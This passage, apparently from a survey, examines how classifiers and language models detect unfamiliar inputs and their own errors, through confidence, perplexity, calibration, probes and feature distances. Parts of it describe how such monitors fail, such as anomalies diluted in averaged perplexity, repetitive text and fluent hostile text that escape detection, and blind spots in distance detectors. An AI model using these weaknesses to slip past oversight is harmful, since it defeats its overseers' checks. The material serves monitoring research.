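Some designs avoid the problem. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, whose scores shrink with distance from the training examples, spread their confidence almost evenly over the classes when an input is far from all of them. The theorem also doesn't apply to networks with layer normalisation, as Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*. Layer normalisation rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard size, which limits the class scores. Transformers, the design behind most language models, typically use it or something similar. But limiting the scores doesn't guarantee low confidence, since a gap of 10 between scores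 is enough for 99.995% confidence.

### Familiar features in new objects

A second mechanism does apply to natural pictures. A new object can share one of the features that separate the familiar classes, like the aeroplane whose tailfin resembles a cat's ear. Suppose the pet classifier adds 3 to its cat score for pointed ears, 2 for whiskers and 2 for a cat's eyes. A cat scores 7 and the aeroplane only 3, but if the aeroplane's dog score is 0, the classifier is 95% confident that it is a cat.

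The aeroplane's cat score is still much lower than a real cat's, so the largest logit could serve as a novelty signal instead of the softmax confidence. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) proposed this after finding that softmax noticeably weakens the signal. It also found that more accurate classifiers tend to detect new classes better. Training seems to produce stronger features for familiar objects than for those the classifier is uncertain about.

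Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that such methods work mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, pictures of those classes strongly activated about ten features on average, while pictures of the other four strongly activated about six.

Dietterich and Guyer blurred the main object in each photograph to find out which features respond to the object and which to the background. They then examined 857 photographs of new classes. In the photograph with the lowest top score, features that normally respond to the familiar object accounted for 6.2 of the total drop of about 7.5 in that score. The photographs that looked least novel activated these features more strongly than familiar objects do on average, so a detector based on missing features cannot flag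 them.

If the hypothesis is right, hiding part of a familiar object should also make it look new. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the familiar objects, the AUROC for telling them from new ones fell from 0.67 to 0.54. Richer features should also improve detection. Training on 80 extra classes, which the detector then ignored, raised the AUROC on ten new CIFAR-100 classes from 0.757 to 0.886. The new classes still activated fewer features than the known ones, so even the better detector appears to have relied on features being absent. Dietterich and Guyer compare this to a 1970 experiment in which kittens that saw only vertical or only horizontal lines for their first months were later virtually blind to the other kind.

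This kind of detector is also likely to fail when a photograph contains both a familiar and a new object, because the familiar one activates all the expected features. Dietterich and Guyer suggest scoring each object separately. The danger is greatest when a new category closely resembles a known one, because classifiers tend to mistake it for the known one with high confidence. Lang (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap" in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*.

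Later researchers have tried to use information that familiar features leave out. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) treats anything in a picture that the known features can't explain as evidence of novelty, and reports fewer misses. In *COSTARR* (2025), Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues suggest that the network contains some of the missing information but suppresses it. During training, a classifier learns small weights for features that don't help separate its classes, and these weights can shrink features that would reveal an unknown object. Comparing the features before and after this weighting improved detection across several types of network.

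### Whether confidence answers the right question

Li and colleagues go further and claim that the usual detectors fail because they measure the wrong things. Confidence measures how clearly one of the known labels fits best, and detectors based on feature distance measure how unusual an input's features are. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different source, and training a classifier only on familiar classes doesn't specifically teach it the features needed to tell.

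The simplest experiments use very few classes. A small network trained on cars and trucks was as confident about dogs as about trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the two. Another network learned to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and a distance-based detector had an AUROC of only 0.537.

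The problem also occurs in large classifiers. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet against three collections of unfamiliar pictures. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet pictures, softmax confidence missed 66.5% of the unfamiliar pictures on average. The largest logit and two related scores each missed more than 60%. On pictures of striped textures, all of these scores did only about as well as random guessing.

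They found something similar with text. A version of the language model BART, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, was right 96.3% of the time on its usual data. Flagging unfamiliar pairs by low softmax confidence missed 95.6% of sentence pairs based on image captions and 82.6% of pairs made from questions and Wikipedia passages, while random flagging would miss 95%. The first result is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because the caption pairs pose the same task with the same three possible answers, and a model that handles them well should be confident about them.

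To find out where the errors come from, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. Real detectors don't have the unfamiliar pictures to train on. On the harder collections even the oracle made mistakes, which they attribute to features that are the same for both kinds of picture. They call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong, because the oracle can only draw a flat boundary through the network's last layer of features. A more flexible classifier, or one that used earlier layers, might do better.

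A second source of error is that detectors have no reliable way to select the most useful features. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions in feature space, the AUROC of a distance-based detector rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar pictures to choose those directions, and the directions that worked best for one collection of pictures made detection worse on others.

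### Scale, ensembles and training on outliers

Larger models trained on more data are better at detecting unfamiliar pictures. With softmax confidence, a standard ResNet-50 missed 77% of pictures from ImageNet-OOD, whose categories don't overlap with the usual ImageNet ones. ViT-G/14, a much larger model first trained on a huge collection of internet pictures, missed 56%. On photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, the share missed fell from 70% to 45%. The oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD fell slowly with model size and was still above 5% for ViT-G/14. Some apparent gains also arose because the earlier training data for several of the best models included the larger ImageNet collection from which ImageNet-OOD was taken, so its categories weren't new to them.

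The case against using ensembles to detect novel inputs is mostly theoretical. Disagreement among separately trained networks measures epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks as familiar data accumulate. Li and colleagues illustrated this with a Bayesian approximation to the last layer of a network that sorted pictures into aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training data grew, detection of novel inputs got worse and approached that of a single ordinary network. This result supports the argument but doesn't test full ensembles, whose members can learn different features. Dietterich and Guyer likewise expect only modest gains from ensembles unless their members differ in what they represent.

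Another approach is to show the classifier unfamiliar inputs during training. In outlier exposure, the classifier learns to spread its confidence evenly over all labels when it sees pictures from an outlier collection. Li and colleagues found that this improved detection on most of their collections of new classes, though not on handwritten digits. But it also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes in a changed style or with added corruption, which the classifier should still be able to label.

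The result depends heavily on the choice of outliers. Hein and colleagues used random noise, adjusted during training to be as misleading as possible. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, this raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.850 to 0.981, but the AUROC on CIFAR-100 images fell slightly, from 0.856 to 0.852. Li and colleagues added an "other" class, with cups and skyscrapers as examples, to a classifier of keyboards and porcupines. It caught bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the familiar classes.

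Outlier exposure also doesn't stop confidence from rising again far from the training data. Rashid and colleagues show this in a two-class example, where confidence first falls outside the training data and then rises again with distance. They add a class whose score depends on the squares of the network's features. The other classes' scores grow only in proportion to the features, so the extra class's score eventually exceeds them. They prove that a ReLU network will then assign almost any sufficiently distant input to the extra class. This guarantee doesn't cover unfamiliar images closer to the training data, and the extra class must still be trained on a collection of outliers.

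*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) found that some apparent failures come from faulty tests. A detector for scanned documents had an AUROC of 0.326 on memos, which were supposed to be a new class. But the model had trained on memos, and they were also among the examples that defined "familiar" for the detector. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the same detector reached 0.911.

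Correcting the tests didn't remove the gap that Li and colleagues describe. Across 19 corrected tests, a linear classifier given the labels separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and detectors without them did worse. In one test on newsgroup posts, with Mac hardware as the new class, the linear classifier scored 0.88 and the other detectors scored 0.51 to 0.60. These results suggest that the features often contain the information needed to recognise novelty, and that the harder problem is finding it without examples of what is new.

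### Catching mistakes and catching novelty

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, judged softmax confidence much more favourably. They compared it with other scores on small photographs, wildlife pictures and medical images, including tests with corrupted pictures, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes and entirely new classes. None of the more elaborate methods beat plain softmax confidence across all the tests. Softmax confidence, or a version averaged over 50 randomly thinned copies of the network, was best or nearly best everywhere except on new classes.

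Jaeger and colleagues measured how often a classifier is wrong on the answers it keeps, averaged over all possible thresholds. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, this error rate was 7.0% with softmax confidence and 8.8% with the largest logit. On corrupted pictures, the rates were 28.9% and 31.2%. When the pictures of new classes came from Tiny ImageNet, the largest logit had the lower error rate, at 27.0% against 32.1%. When they were house numbers, its rate was slightly higher, at 54.4% against 53.3%.

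These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues because detecting mistakes and detecting novelty are different tasks. Suppose a pet classifier receives 1,000 pictures, with these invented figures:

| Pictures | Number | Classifier's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cats and dogs | 800 | 40 |
| Cartoon cats and dogs | 180 | 60 |
| Aeroplanes | 20 | 20 |

A perfect novelty detector flags all 200 cartoons and aeroplanes. It catches 80 of the classifier's 120 mistakes, but misses the 40 on ordinary pets and raises 120 false alarms on cartoons that the classifier labelled correctly. Suppose a confidence threshold catches all 100 mistakes on cats and dogs, including cartoons, but none of the aeroplanes, which are the only pictures with new content. It catches 83% of the mistakes, compared with 67% for the novelty detector.

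Jaeger and colleagues object that researchers often say they want to catch a classifier's mistakes but then test whether it can recognise a different dataset. Confidence is well suited to catching mistakes, because ambiguous pictures tend to get both low confidence and wrong answers. Softmax confidence generally performed best, but it lost that lead on new classes, where every answer is wrong and the two tasks largely coincide. Signals of novelty can also help to catch mistakes. In *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025) raised accuracy by discarding answers on pictures far from the training data in the feature space of a separate model.

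Some of the poor results for softmax confidence are due to rounding. Computers usually store confidences with 32 bits, which rounds values very close to 1 to exactly 1 and erases the differences between the most confident answers. Jaeger and colleagues found that this happened on 82% of the test pictures for a large transformer trained on CIFAR-10. Switching to 64 bits raised the AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones from 0.86 to 0.95, with no change to the network.

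## Language models' probabilities, stated confidence and internal probes on unfamiliar text

A language model is both a generative model, because it assigns a likelihood to any text, and a classifier, because it chooses each token of its answer from a fixed vocabulary. An overseer who wants to know whether a text is new to the model can therefore check the likelihood of the input or the probability of the answer. The overseer can also check the confidence stated in the model's output, or the output of a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text).

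Suppose someone asks a model about a tax rule that changed after its training ended.

| Signal | What it measures | Likely result for the changed tax rule |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the input | How predictable the wording is | Ordinary, because the question uses familiar words |
| Probability of the answer | How strongly the model favours one answer over others | High, if the old rule was common in the training data |
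| Stated confidence | The number the model writes when someone asks how sure it is | Low only if training linked such questions with doubt |
| Probe | Whatever property its training labels marked, such as truth | May count the old rule as true |

Only perplexity describes the input. The other three usually describe the answer, so at best they show that the model is likely to be wrong. A probe could be trained to recognise novelty directly, but this would require examples of novel text, and researchers have mostly tested probes that predict truth or correctness. Probes also require access to the model's internals, whereas stated confidence is available through a chat interface.

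### Perplexity of long and repetitive text

Perplexity carries some information about novelty. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with OLMo, a family of models with public training data. A statement's perplexity correlated strongly with how often its word sequences occurred in that data.

Those were single statements. In a longer text, averaging over tokens can hide a short anomaly. Take a conversation of 500 tokens, and call the negative logarithm of a token's probability its surprise. Suppose 495 ordinary tokens have an average surprise of 2 nats, and five strange ones have 10 nats each, which means the model gave each of them a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The average is

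(495 × 2 + 5 × 10) / 500 = 2.08

The five tokens raise the perplexity only from 7.4 to 8.0, and a slightly more technical topic could easily raise it more. In a 5,000-token conversation, the same five tokens would raise the average surprise by just 0.008 nats.

*On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation* (Hsu, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) reports this dilution in models that predict tokens of recorded speech. When the speaker or the background noise changed abruptly, surprise rose only briefly, and averaging over the whole recording obscured the rise. One of the paper's remedies is to slide a short window along the sequence and keep the highest average. In the conversation above, a 20-token window containing all five strange tokens has an average surprise of 4 nats and a perplexity of 55. But the conversation has 481 such windows, and a rare surname or a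 serial number in any of them can cause a false alarm. Windows may also work less well for text, which Hsu and colleagues expect to depend more on distant context than sound does.

Repetitive text has the opposite problem, because its perplexity can be very low whatever its source. Suppose someone repeats a nonsense phrase of ten tokens 50 times. The model's average surprise might be 10 nats per token on the first copy and 2 nats on the second, then perhaps 0.05 nats on the rest, because the model can copy what came before. The average over the whole text is then 0.29 nats per token and the perplexity is 1.3, far below that of an ordinary conversation, although nobody has written this text before. Forms, logs and standard legal phrases show a milder version of the same effect. The image models rated plain grey squares as most likely for much the same reason, because even a badly fitting model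 can predict most of the output of a low-entropy source.

Fluent hostile text can also have ordinary perplexity. Perplexity measured over whole conversations helps safety classifiers somewhat in detecting unfamiliar kinds of harm, but Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* that many cases still went undetected.

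### Early work on self-assessment

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested whether Anthropic's models could predict their own correctness. The largest, a 52-billion-parameter model, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. But when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and the model chose that option too rarely even after seeing examples. That option matters most for novelty detection, because a pet classifier would need it when shown an aeroplane.

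For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues let the model write an answer, then asked it whether the answer was true and measured the probability it gave to "True", called P(True). Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually lay near 50%. With 20 examples from the same task, it was reasonably well calibrated, but an overseer can't supply such examples for a task that nobody anticipated.

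They also trained the model to predict, before answering, whether it would get a question right, and called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". For each question in a trivia collection, they sampled 30 answers and used the share of correct ones as the training target. They then tested the predictor on other tasks. AUROC here is the chance that a question the model can usually answer gets a higher score than one it usually can't.

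| Task | AUROC after training on trivia | AUROC after training on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Completing stories (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The predictor did better than guessing on every new task, but on three of the four it did much worse than on trivia. Its calibration was often poor. On the stories, nearly all the probabilities it gave were low, even for questions the model could answer. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), was 0.431, while answering "50%" every time would have given 0.25.

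P(IK) does not always drop on new tasks, so a drop cannot serve as a reliable novelty alarm. The maths problems were new in both columns of the table, but the extra training turned a mostly underconfident predictor into an overconfident one on those problems, and nobody could have known in advance which way it would err.

### What post-training does to calibration

Developers turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant through post-training, usually by fine-tuning it on example answers and then using reinforcement learning to reward answers that people prefer or automatic checks score highly. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human preferences looked badly miscalibrated, but that flattening its probabilities by one fixed amount largely corrected this on three tests. They warned that more intensive training might cause miscalibration that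 such a simple adjustment couldn't fix.

Post-training made confidence much less reliable in newer open models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on multiple-choice questions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 6 percentage points for the base models and 19 for the post-trained ones. In the usual chat format, it was 22. Accuracy rose by about 5 points over the same steps.

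They also found that the model was on average 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer when it appeared as the model's own reply than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. The size of the gap depended on how the researchers asked. This bias matters for any model that checks its own work. Moving the answer into the user's message improved calibration without retraining.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation for the difference in calibration between base and post-trained models. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped answers with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If a base model were right only 60% of the time when this confidence was 70%, it could lower its training loss by making those answers slightly less likely, and ordinary training should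 find such an easy improvement. Reinforcement learning optimises a reward instead, so it has no such tendency to correct confidence.

The argument also requires that the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed. A model that reasons step by step often can't do this, because its final answer depends on the reasoning. Across more than 650 experiments, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, while post-trained models and models that reasoned step by step often weren't. But the theory covers only questions like those in the training data.

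Scoring rules add to the problem because most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score (*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, a 2026 overview). Post-training still leaves some useful information in a model's confidence. Li, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* that, on maths problems, reinforcement learning gave the most reliable confidence for choosing among finished solutions, while fine-tuning on examples gave the best signal for when to stop reasoning early.

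### Stated confidence in recent models

Developers often hide the token probabilities of the largest commercial models, so researchers ask the models to state their confidence as a number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Guessing among the four options and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access. Five models did worse than the guessing baseline, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

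Fifty of the questions asked about facts that a model could hardly have learned, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. On these, models tended to lower their confidence to 25%, and the best ones were slightly underconfident because they guessed right more than a quarter of the time. This is the most encouraging evidence that stated confidence can serve as a warning sign. But these questions are obviously hard to answer, so the result may not carry over to questions that look routine, such as the one about the changed tax rule.

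Open research problems are a harder test because a model cannot have memorized the answers. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. After they removed unsuitable entries, 87 remained. The model's average stated chance of success was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine.

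| Stated chance | Problems | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

The model's confidence ratings were far too high, but they ranked the problems fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.714. That figure is rough because there were only nine successes. The test also can't show whether the model's confidence drops on new problems in general, because the researchers asked only for problems it rated at 50% or more.

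Ranking answers by confidence fails when a model gives nearly every answer the same confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence in almost all its answers between 90 and 100, averaging about 98, but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 spread its ratings more widely and was closer to calibrated. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on the narrow task of guessing the age of a text's author. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher on wrong answers, so sending the low-confidence answers to a person would not have helped.

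### Truthfulness probes on unfamiliar wording

Even if a model's stated confidence is unreliable, its internal activations might contain better information. Earlier work found that simple probes could separate true statements from false ones. Haller and colleagues tested whether such probes still work when a statement looks less like the training data.

The study used ten models from four families and four collections of statements and questions. It made the statements less familiar by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating them, changing the word order to resemble the speech of the film character Yoda, or translating them into French and Spanish. It measured unfamiliarity by average perplexity. The study compared a linear probe, a small neural network and P(True), and trained new probes for each altered version so that a drop in performance couldn't come from using a probe trained on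 a different version of the statements.

For Llama 3.1 8B on simple factual statements, the linear probe, the neural-network probe and P(True), the model's self-assessment, all began with an AUROC of at least 0.96 and got worse as perplexity rose. P(True) declined fastest, with a standardised slope of −0.64, compared with −0.46 for the neural-network probe and −0.43 for the linear probe. The decline was nearly as steep, or steeper, on questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. Larger models did not reliably decline less, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model had the steepest decline with the neural-network probe.

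Translation was an exception because it barely raised perplexity but hurt the probes more than that small rise would predict. An overseer relying on perplexity to detect novelty would have had little warning that the probes' truth signal had weakened.

Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge depends on a statement's superficial resemblance to their training data. But the alterations are artificial, and heavy typos can make a statement hard for a person to judge too. The translation result is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because a model that has learned French can read it easily.

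### A probe that checks the model's answer

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) reports a more favourable result for information supplied in the prompt. Each prompt paired eight nouns with eight action words, added 64 random tokens as a distraction, and then asked which action belonged to one of the nouns. The pairs changed every time, so a model couldn't answer from memory. A linear probe predicted the correct action from the model's internal state just before the answer.

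The probe was sometimes right when the model was wrong. Across 14 models with enough errors to measure, its accuracy on those errors was on average 19.6 percentage points above the 12.5% expected from picking one of the eight actions at random. The researchers used this to build an error detector:

score = probe confidence × (+1 if probe and model agree, −1 if they disagree)

If the probe is 80% confident in "sweep" and the model also answers "sweep", the score is 0.8. If the model answers "paint" instead, the score is −0.8, which marks the answer as suspect. Across 16 models, this score separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's own confidence did, by 0.079 in AUROC. The probe's confidence on its own gave no measurable gain, so the benefit came from checking whether the probe and the model disagreed. The advantage over predictive entropy, which measures how evenly the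 model spreads its probability over the possible answers, was 0.025 and could be due to chance.

Ravulapalli and colleagues then froze the probes of six models and changed the conditions. The table shows how much higher the detector's AUROC was than that of the model's own confidence, averaged over the six models.

| Condition | Average advantage | Lowest of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.120 | 0.018 |
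| New nouns and actions | 0.110 | 0.039 |
| New distracting text | 0.104 | 0.032 |
| New amount of distraction | 0.086 | 0.040 |
| New words and new text | 0.074 | −0.081 |
| New amount and new text | 0.073 | −0.149 |

The average over the three single changes is 0.100, and every model kept an advantage under each of them. With two changes at once, the method did worse than the model's own confidence for one model, OLMoE-1B-7B. The task is synthetic and has one-word answers, so it is not yet known how well the method works on ordinary conversations.

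The two probe studies measured different things, which may be why their results seem to conflict. Haller and colleagues measured how well a probe works, while Ravulapalli and colleagues measured how much better it works than the model's confidence. A probe can keep that lead even if both get worse. In the earlier study, P(True) fell faster than either probe, which fits this reading. The tasks also differ. A model's knowledge of a fact from training may be tied to the wording in which it learned the fact, whereas it can read a pair of words directly from the prompt. A probe may therefore be more useful for catching a model that misreads a new document than for catching one that lacks the relevant knowledge.

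### Novelty detectors applied to wrong answers

Probes need labelled training examples. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, avoided this requirement by borrowing two novelty detectors from image classification. The researchers treat each step of an answer as a classification in which every token in the vocabulary is a class. NCI measures how closely the model's internal features align with the weights of the top-scoring token. fDBD measures how far the features would have to move before a different token scored highest. Each score is averaged over all the tokens in an answer, and a low value suggests an error.

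The original detectors need the average features of the training data, which outsiders can't compute for a language model. Liu and colleagues replaced that average with the point where the model favours no token over any other, which they can calculate from the model's weights. They also limited fDBD to the most likely alternative tokens, since the distance to an irrelevant token is always large and is a poor indicator of the model's doubt. The table gives AUROCs for telling wrong answers from right ones. Perplexity is measured on the model's answer, not on the input.

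| Model and task | Perplexity | P(True) | NCI | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, common sense | 0.632 | 0.477 | 0.661 | 0.692 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, school maths | 0.696 | 0.510 | 0.763 | 0.764 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, algebra | 0.729 | 0.394 | 0.744 | 0.762 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, common sense | 0.619 | 0.680 | 0.716 | 0.725 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, school maths | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.758 | 0.772 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, algebra | 0.717 | 0.729 | 0.782 | 0.782 |

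The borrowed detectors beat perplexity and P(True) in every row, with almost no extra computation. P(True) was no better than guessing on the small Llama model and clearly worse than guessing on algebra, so the encouraging results of 2022 don't carry over to every model and prompt.

These tests measure errors on standard benchmarks, so they don't show that the detectors recognise unfamiliar text. The distance to the nearest competing token measures how strongly the model prefers one answer, and a model can strongly prefer the old tax rule. Averaging can also hide one bad step in a long derivation among hundreds of confident ones. Short answers avoid that dilution, but Liu and colleagues report that their advantage can shrink on trivia questions, where right and wrong answers are often only a few tokens long.

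## Signals of novelty other than likelihood and confidence

Likelihood and confidence take almost no extra computation, because a model already produces them in normal operation. Other novelty signals need something extra, such as stored training data, a second model or examples of outliers. Each works well on some unfamiliar inputs and badly on others, and none has performed best on every test in the largest comparisons.

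### Distance in feature space

A network turns each input into a list of features, the internal numbers from which its last layer computes the output. An input can have unusual features even when the network is confident about its label, so a detector can measure how far those features lie from the training data's. Ordinary distance is a poor measure because some features vary much more than others. The Mahalanobis distance d corrects for this:

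d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the input's features, μ is the mean of the training features, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. If a network has two independent features with standard deviations of 10 and 1, the formula divides the first feature's squared offset from the mean by 100 and the second's by 1.

| Input | Features | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance | Familiar inputs farther out |
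|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (12, 0) | 12 | 1.2 | 49% |
| B | (0, 4) | 4 | 4 | 0.03% |

B is a third as far from the mean as A but far more unusual. The last column assumes that the features follow a bell curve.

For a classifier, detectors usually measure the Mahalanobis distance from an input's features to each class mean and keep the smallest. This assumes that each class forms a single cloud of features and that all the clouds have the same shape. If the training features formed a ring, their mean would lie in the empty middle, and an input whose features matched that mean would have a distance of zero.

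A nearest-neighbour detector doesn't need that assumption. It measures the distance from the input to its k-th closest training example, for some fixed k, and an input in the middle of the ring is far from all of them. However, the detector has to store the training features and search them for every new input. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) warn in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of about 40 detection methods, that this can greatly slow detection and that the stored features can leak private training data.

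On ImageNet, the original Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.554 on the harder sets of unfamiliar images, compared with 0.711 for nearest neighbours and 0.760 for softmax confidence. On the easier sets, nearest neighbours did better than confidence, with 0.902 against 0.852.

Later versions of the Mahalanobis detector do better. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, first rescale every feature list to the same length and then use a score called VarRatio:

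S = log(smallest d²) − log(variance of d² across the classes)

The variance of an input's squared distances to the classes can help signal novelty if a familiar input is close to one class and far from the rest, while a new input is about equally far from all of them. With three classes, squared distances of 2, 9 and 10 have a variance of 12.7, while 8, 9 and 10 have a variance of 0.7, so VarRatio gives the second input a much higher novelty score. It averaged an AUROC of 0.891 across 11 ImageNet networks.

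A confidence score tends to confuse new pictures with familiar ones that the classifier gets wrong. Distance does this less, an advantage that the averages don't show. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger separated the two problems in *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), using 56 ImageNet classifiers. The table gives average AUROCs. GRAM is a detector that compares statistics of the features in many layers with their usual values.

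| Signal | New pictures against familiar ones classified correctly | New pictures against familiar ones classified wrongly | Wrong answers against right ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

GRAM responds almost only to novelty and is useless for catching mistakes on familiar pictures. Detecting both novel pictures and mistakes on familiar ones would require two signals.

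### The Invisible Gorilla effect

In the two-feature example, a large shift in a highly variable feature counts for little. This is reasonable when familiar inputs vary in the same way, but it can also hide something new. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* that most detectors are better at noticing a foreign object in a picture when it resembles what the classifier was trained to examine. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white shirts often failed to see a person in a black gorilla suit.

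In their main test, Anthony and colleagues trained classifiers to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones on photographs without ink marks or colour charts, then checked whether detectors would flag photographs that had them. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles a lesion, than for black ink. Researchers usually assume the opposite, that an outlier is harder to detect the more it resembles the training data.

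The study covered 40 detection methods in 3,795 configurations, on seven benchmarks and three network designs, with 25 random seeds. Anthony and colleagues labelled 11,355 images by the colour of the artefact. They also recoloured the charts in the images, turning red ones black and green ones the colour of a lesion, to rule out other differences between the photographs as the explanation. Most methods still did worse when the colour was unlike a lesion's.

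An experiment with chest X-rays tested the cause more directly. The classifiers were trained to detect enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and the artefacts were squares covering 1% of the image. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was on average 6.31% lower for dark squares than for bright ones. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images and retrained the classifiers, the AUROC was instead 4.28% lower for bright squares. The squares hadn't changed, so the reversal must come from the features the classifiers had learned.

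On the real skin photographs, detectors based on hidden features lost 7.1 percentage points of AUROC on average when the artefact had a dissimilar colour, while detectors based on confidence lost 1.5. Anthony and colleagues found that features more sensitive to artefact colour also tended to vary more in the training data (correlation 0.47). This fits the two-feature example, because the Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to features that vary more. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap, but finding them required examples of artefacts in both similar and dissimilar colours. Randomly changing the colours of the training images helped some detectors and hurt others.

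Detecting the artefacts matters because classification accuracy fell by 20 percentage points on photographs with purple ink and by 9 points on those with black ink. The effect applies to artefacts that are already hard to detect, so the study left out large colour charts, which were easy to detect in any colour. The study also found the effect in photographs of pills and metal nuts. The nearest-neighbour detector's score fell from 0.710 to 0.369 on the nuts, but the two tests had only 18 and 16 unfamiliar images.

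### Averaging over the tokens of a text

A language model computes a list of features for each token, so a distance-based detector has to combine these lists, usually by averaging them and taking the Mahalanobis distance of the average. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail. Suppose every familiar text has two tokens, one with features near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), and every unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). The features of every text average to about (0, 0), so a detector that uses only the averages can't distinguish familiar texts from unfamiliar ones.

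AP-OOD learns which tokens to emphasise. For a learned direction w, it gives token s the weight

exp(β w·zₛ) / Σ exp(β w·z)

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the text and β sets how uneven the weights are. It then compares the weighted average of w·z with the same quantity for the whole training corpus, squares the difference and adds up the results for many directions. With β at 0, every token has equal weight, and the method can reproduce the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. In the two-token example, take w = (1, 1) and β = 1. The familiar tokens have w·z values of 2 and −2, and the weighted average is 1.93 because nearly all the weight goes to the first. Both unfamiliar tokens have a value of 0, so their average is 0, and the squared difference from the corpus is about 3.7.

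Hofmann and colleagues compared this with other signals on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on the Pile, a broad collection of text. The table gives AUROCs.

| Signal | 4chan posts | Company annual reports | Covid articles | Clinical notes | Twitter posts | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.651 | 0.483 | 0.895 | 0.859 | 0.992 | 0.776 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.353 | 0.547 | 0.755 | 0.757 | 0.979 | 0.678 |
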